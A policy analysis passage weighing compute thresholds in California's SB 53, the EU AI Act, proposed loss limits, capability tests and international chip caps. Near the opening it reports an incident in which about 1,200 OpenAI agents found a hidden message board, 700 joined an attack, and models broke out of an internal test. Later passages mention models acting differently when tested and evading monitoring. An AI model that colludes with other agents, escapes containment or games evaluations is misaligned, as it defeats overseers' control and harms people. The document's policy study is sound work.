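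The number of copies of a model that a company runs also matters, but training compute doesn't measure it. Mission Local reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack.

A compute threshold also doesn't account for where and how a company uses a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says its models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test when they broke out. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so lowering the threshold would not extend that requirement to models used only in internal tests. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

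A distilled model's compute total also leaves out the training of the stronger model it learned from. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but this adds little to the total. Generating 10 billion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

New York's 2025 bill tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million. V3's declared cost of $5.6 million was above that threshold, but the bill would have covered V3 only if the model it learned from had also exceeded 10^26 operations. GPT-4, for example, had taken only about a fifth of that.

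Both the EU and California count the developer's own fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. R1 took about 5% more chip-hours than V3 and was much better at mathematics and programming. Once an open-weight model is released, other people can fine-tune it on their own chips. Someone could use a few thousand chip-hours to remove its safeguards or train it for hacking, and the total would barely change.

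### The case against thresholds and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that a threshold makes sense only if risk changes predictably as compute rises, and that nobody had shown this. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but not which abilities will appear at a given scale. When she wrote, no deployed model was known to have used 10^26 FLOP, so there was no evidence of a particular change in abilities or risk at that scale.

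Hooker also argued that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and more compute when a model is used can all improve it without a larger training run. She gave examples of small models that had overtaken much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk.

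The example is weaker than it looks, because parameters are not compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. A fivefold reduction between models released about seven months apart is still large and supports Hooker's point about drift, but it doesn't show that compute and performance are no longer related.

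In *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a more modest case for thresholds than the one Hooker criticized. They agreed that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not be used alone to decide which safety measures a developer must take. They proposed using it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A model above the threshold would trigger a notification, then evaluations and a risk assessment, and those results would determine what the developer had to do.

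Heim and Koessler thought compute was better than any alternative for that limited purpose. It correlates with capability, a developer can calculate it before training starts, measuring it costs almost nothing, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but they cost more and come later. Heim and Koessler also expected governments to update their figures and combine them with other measures.

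Of these advantages, the one that has held up best is that developers can calculate compute early and cheaply, which is not true of any other measure. The correlation with capability is weaker than it looked in 2024, since Qwen3 scored within two points of Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the estimated compute. Outsiders' ability to verify compute has held up worst. Public estimates of Claude's training compute were too high, and V3's total depends on a token count that only DeepSeek can confirm.

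The evidence bears out Hooker's prediction for California's threshold of 10^26. The threshold misses most of the models that a leading American company released in 2026, including some at the frontier. It would also have failed as a first filter by Heim and Koessler's standard. A filter should err on the side of catching too many models, because the next stage can clear harmless ones, but a dangerous model that the filter misses gets no further review.

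The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does better. It probably still covers most of the leading American models, and Kimi K3 if Cunningham's estimate is right. But it missed V3 and Qwen3, which were close behind the frontier, and with each year of progress, stronger models will fall below it.

The EU and California differ more in how they treat models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users, so the EU's threshold serves as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler intended. SB 53 grants no equivalent power, so California's duties for individual models depend only on the 10^26 threshold. Hooker warned against using compute this way, and Heim and Koessler never defended it.

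## Ways to revise or replace a compute threshold

### Lowering the figure

A legislature can cover many of the models that California's threshold misses by lowering it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

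The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies Anthropic's proposal would cover. Few of them would be newly regulated, since one model above 10^26 FLOP already makes a company a frontier developer in California. The proposal would increase the number of regulated models more than the number of regulated companies. It would cover GPT-5, estimated at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and every Claude model between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning's forecasts, which count all developers, imply about twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2028, though Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exclude some of them. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 would still be below the threshold.

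David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he wrote in October that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the end of November he said that a 10^25 FLOP cutoff could impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed cutoff.

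Anthropic's disclosure a few days later that some frontier models had used less than 10^26 FLOP undercuts that comparison. Sacks's "eventually" is better supported. Renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $16 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests address this for now, if the final law includes them.

The draft bill also has critics who want more regulation. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who describes the draft as the June framework translated into legislative language. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic opened negotiations with a compromise instead of asking for what it thinks is needed.

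Cutting a compute threshold tenfold offsets 2.1 years of efficiency gains if training efficiency triples each year, or 1.3 years if it grows sixfold each year. If 10^26 was the right threshold when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, 10^25 would be right until late 2027 at the slower rate, but only until January 2027 at the faster one. A legislature that adopts 10^25 next year may find it out of date by the time it takes effect.

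### Letting a regulator or a formula change it

The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold by delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. In California, the Department of Technology gives advice once a year, and the legislature must pass a new law to change the threshold. If a year passes between the advice and the new threshold, training will have become three to six times more efficient.

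A power to update the threshold is useful only if the regulator uses it well. The Commission could leave the threshold unchanged for years or raise it under pressure from developers. American legislators may also be reluctant to grant such a power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign laws up to June 2026, finds that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

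A formula written into the statute would avoid both delay and discretion. To keep covering a fixed capability, the law could divide the figure by an assumed yearly efficiency gain. If the assumption is wrong, the error compounds. A formula that assumes a threefold gain when the true gain is sixfold is off by a factor of two after one year and eight after three:

(6 ÷ 3)^3 = 8

The published estimates of the gain run from about twofold to sixtyfold, so legislators would be choosing the rate with little to go on.

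Another kind of formula would set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the previous year's largest training run. That suits a law about frontier developers. Suppose the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year. The threshold rises from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in three years. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to match a model trained at the original threshold falls to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The law would then not cover models trained with up to 1,700 times as much compute as that capability requires.

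This formula also depends on knowing how much compute the largest training run used. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said publicly that laboratories usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, and that disclosing Anthropic's had a downside. A regulator would need the power to require laboratories to report their totals confidentially.

### Testing what the model can do

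A capability test measures the finished model, so it doesn't go out of date when training takes less compute. Anthropic's framework says it "may make sense" to add a capability threshold as the FLOP needed to train dangerous models fall. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research.

A law could use a test like the British and American ones of Kimi K3's hacking skills. For example, it could cover any model able to run arbitrary code on the target in at least one of the 41 Chrome tasks. In July 2026, such a law would have covered the strongest American models but not K3, even though K3 beat them at front-end coding.

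Building such tests is expensive, and governments need skilled staff, tasks that developers have not trained on, and an agreed way to decide what counts as a pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation. It finds that OpenAI specified the override of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. Policymakers would have to supply most of the missing details.

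A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that fails 41 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence, and a user can try far more often than an examiner. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects them to get better at this and expects today's main methods of auditing them to become less effective.

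The most serious limitation of a test is that the model must already exist. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, one government could not prove to another that every copy was gone. A test therefore works best for decisions about release, which is how Anthropic wants to use it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's framework would let governments block the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, and would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue.

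The test remains valid when training gets cheaper, but more developers could fail it, including some unknown to regulators. A government still needs compute, spending or some other signal to decide whom to test.

### Covering the developer instead of the model

A law can also impose duties on companies above a certain size, whatever their individual models cost to train. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, goes furthest in this direction. It would cover any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay.

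In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two restrictions that would begin in April 2027. A covered company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research. It also could not use a new model internally to automate AI research until a set period had passed since it last changed the model's weights. During that period, it could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work. They support the bill because they want to slow AI development, and they have advised one of its sponsors.

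These duties cover activity that a count of training FLOP leaves out, including experiments and internal use of unreleased models. Auditors already check a large company's spending, but only the developer knows how many tokens it used for a training run. The compute condition in SB 27 adds little because a 10^25 FLOP run costs less than 2% of the $1 billion a company must spend to qualify.

A threshold set in dollars also becomes outdated. Anthropic's computing bill for all of 2023 was less than $500 million. If only a quarter of its bill for the third quarter of 2026 went to research, its spending on research computing would now pass $1 billion in about five weeks. More companies will cross a $1 billion threshold as the industry grows, so legislators would have to raise it from time to time to keep the law aimed at the largest companies.

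As training becomes more efficient, a spending threshold misses more developers of capable models. A follower can reproduce last year's capabilities for far less than $1 billion, and distillation lowers the cost further. Rules based on spending suit risks from leading companies, such as automated AI research, but would do little about a small developer that publishes a dangerous model.

### Limiting pretraining loss

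Pachocki proposed a different measure in November 2026, when he published OpenAI's loss record. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss when loss is measured with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.7 is therefore a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

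One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test text. At the rate of decline Cotra and Denain measured since February, a developer at a loss of 0.8 would reach that range in eight or nine months. OpenAI is already below 0.8.

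If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, a loss limit still covers the resulting model, but a compute threshold no longer does. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Ajeya Cotra of METR both welcomed the idea of a loss limit.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes these drawbacks and gives Kaplan's figures.

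A limit on pretraining loss would miss everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had raised a similar problem with laws that rely on the scale of pretraining. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight reasoning models holds more widely, a loss limit would fail to cover about half of the progress.

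Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which a very capable model avoids the letter Z by giving every token that contains it a probability of zero. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because loss grows without limit as the probability given to a token in the text approaches zero. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but to catch subtler versions they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model themselves to bring out hidden abilities.

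Even honest figures are hard to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, its loss is 0.8 per token. If the other uses 1,600, its loss is 0.625, and a limit of 0.7 stops only the second company. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the discrepancy, as long as both companies use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

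The third objection is that if companies can no longer improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks for training models) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica adds, from the same reply, that companies could spend the wait finding better training methods.

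Larsen and colleagues call those unused methods an overhang. If a limit lasted a year while efficiency grew threefold and training compute 4.6-fold, a company could increase its effective compute almost 14-fold as soon as the limit ended. Someone could also leak or steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict algorithmic research as well, but they still support the limit on its own. The limit would still help overall unless the later jump did more harm than the delay did good.

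Their support is reasonable if the limit is a first step. On its own, it would probably not hold back capability for long, since Larsen and colleagues themselves find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with Dario Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model to develop stronger ones, much as SB 27 would require.

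### Caps in international agreements

All of these options depend on a government that can question the developer. Rival states cannot count on being able to question each other's developers, so proposals for international agreements mostly control the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them set figures, and their lead authors are Aaron Scher, Ananthi Al Ramiah, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre.

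| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 in post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

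The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher's ban would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, while Aguirre's and Miotti's would have allowed every model with a training compute figure in the table of models and thresholds above. The cluster limits given in FLOP/s are equivalent to about 100 to 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

Sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, would need 5.7 years at 35% utilisation to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster below Scher's limit could not finish a banned run soon enough to be useful. The limit leaves a wide margin because developers might link clusters over the internet. Barnett treats such distributed training as one of the main ways to evade an agreement, and suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their size.

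Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs. Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from doing banned work, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find hidden chips. The first two remain feasible as a cap gets lower. Inspectors can switch off a monitored site if they cannot tell what it is being used for, and so few factories make advanced chips and memory that governments could track production.

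Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as sites shrink. The FLOP in the table assume 35% utilisation.

| Site | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | About 10 megawatts of power and an unusually large cooling plant |
| 1,000 H100e | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
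| 100 H100e | 2.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 | A 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |

The evidence for the first row comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out that a state actively hiding a site could conceal one much larger than 10,000 H100e.

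On these figures, satellites could help enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP, since a site with 10,000 H100e would take about nine years to reach that threshold. They would be of little use for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, because a container of chips could exceed that in a year.

### Why an unrecorded stock matters more as efficiency improves

Inspectors who can't find small sites have to rely on records to account for every chip, but the records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, though they think the true number with no known owner may be around a million. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to particular sites.

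Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for, because, as Barnett notes, they may leave no trace in the financial and supply-chain records that inspectors would use. Suppose China joined an agreement and declared 99% of the 660,000 H100e that, by Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The other 1% would be 6,600 H100e, and in a year at 35% utilisation they could perform:

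6,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 35% × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is enough for about 72 runs of 10^24 FLOP or seven runs of 10^25, but a single run of 10^26 would take the same chips almost 17 months.

If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the missing 1% of chips is a modest problem. If training efficiency triples every year, the same capability will take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years, and the same hidden chips could then produce it 58 times a year.

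The chip count must become more accurate at the same rate. A 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 370 H100s, or about 1/1,800 of the smuggled total. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that total is 290,000 to 1.6 million, a range thousands of times larger than the 370 chips inspectors would have to rule out.

Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, and many of them probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres, where Beijing could find and declare them. But Washington could not check the declaration against export records, because the chips do not appear there. Barnett expects other gaps too, because governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or may stockpile chips before an agreement begins.

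### Whether the window is closing

Barnett concludes that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI and should act while they still have it. As algorithms improve, governments have to keep lowering a training cap, and the runs that exceed it fit on smaller, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, hardware controls would be useless. He classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

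For this reason, Scher's agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks inspectors could interview the relatively few people able to advance the frontier. Interviews would stop working if AI systems did the research themselves, and a state could still run a classified programme.

How soon the window closes depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. On LessWrong, backslashN feared that unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous, but Anthropic's disclosure leaves open how much compute its strongest models took. The time left before a run fits on a site that satellites may miss is:

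years = log (compute needed today ÷ 2.7 × 10^25) ÷ log (yearly efficiency gain)

Here 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP is what 10,000 H100s perform in 90 days.

| Compute needed today | 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 years | 9 months | 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 3.3 years | 2 years | 11 months |
| 10^28 FLOP | 5.4 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |

People who agree on every number in this table can still disagree about urgency, because nobody knows which row applies. The last column uses the fastest estimate for matching an existing capability. That estimate has weak support, but it fits the case where a legal developer has already built the dangerous model and a secret project is trying to match it. An agreement that stopped anyone from building the model first would have more time. Newer chips shorten all these times because they perform more operations for the same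 power and cooling.

Barnett is right about the direction, and his advice to start early is sensible because tracking new chips costs far less than searching for old ones. The uncertainty about which row applies makes it hard to choose a cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would cover far more of the capabilities people worry about, but inspectors could enforce it only with an almost complete record of the world's chips. They could enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP with much poorer records, but Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that much progress would continue below it.

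| Option | Purpose it suits | Effect of more efficient training |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fixed figure | Restoring coverage quickly under an existing law | Out of date again in about one to two years |
| Figure that a regulator can change | Keeping a law usable for many years | Depends on prompt updates and good estimates |
| Formula that falls with efficiency | Covering one fixed level of capability | An error in the assumed rate compounds |
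| Formula tied to the largest runs | Watching only the leading developers | Smaller models outside the law become more capable |
| Capability test | Deciding whether a company may release a model | The test stays valid, but more developers need testing |
| Revenue or research spending | Governing internal use and automated research at large companies | Cheap followers escape |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Slowing pretraining among companies that share data | More developers can reach the limit, and post-training continues |
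| International cap on training | Preventing anyone from creating a given capability | Hidden chips become sufficient to break the cap |
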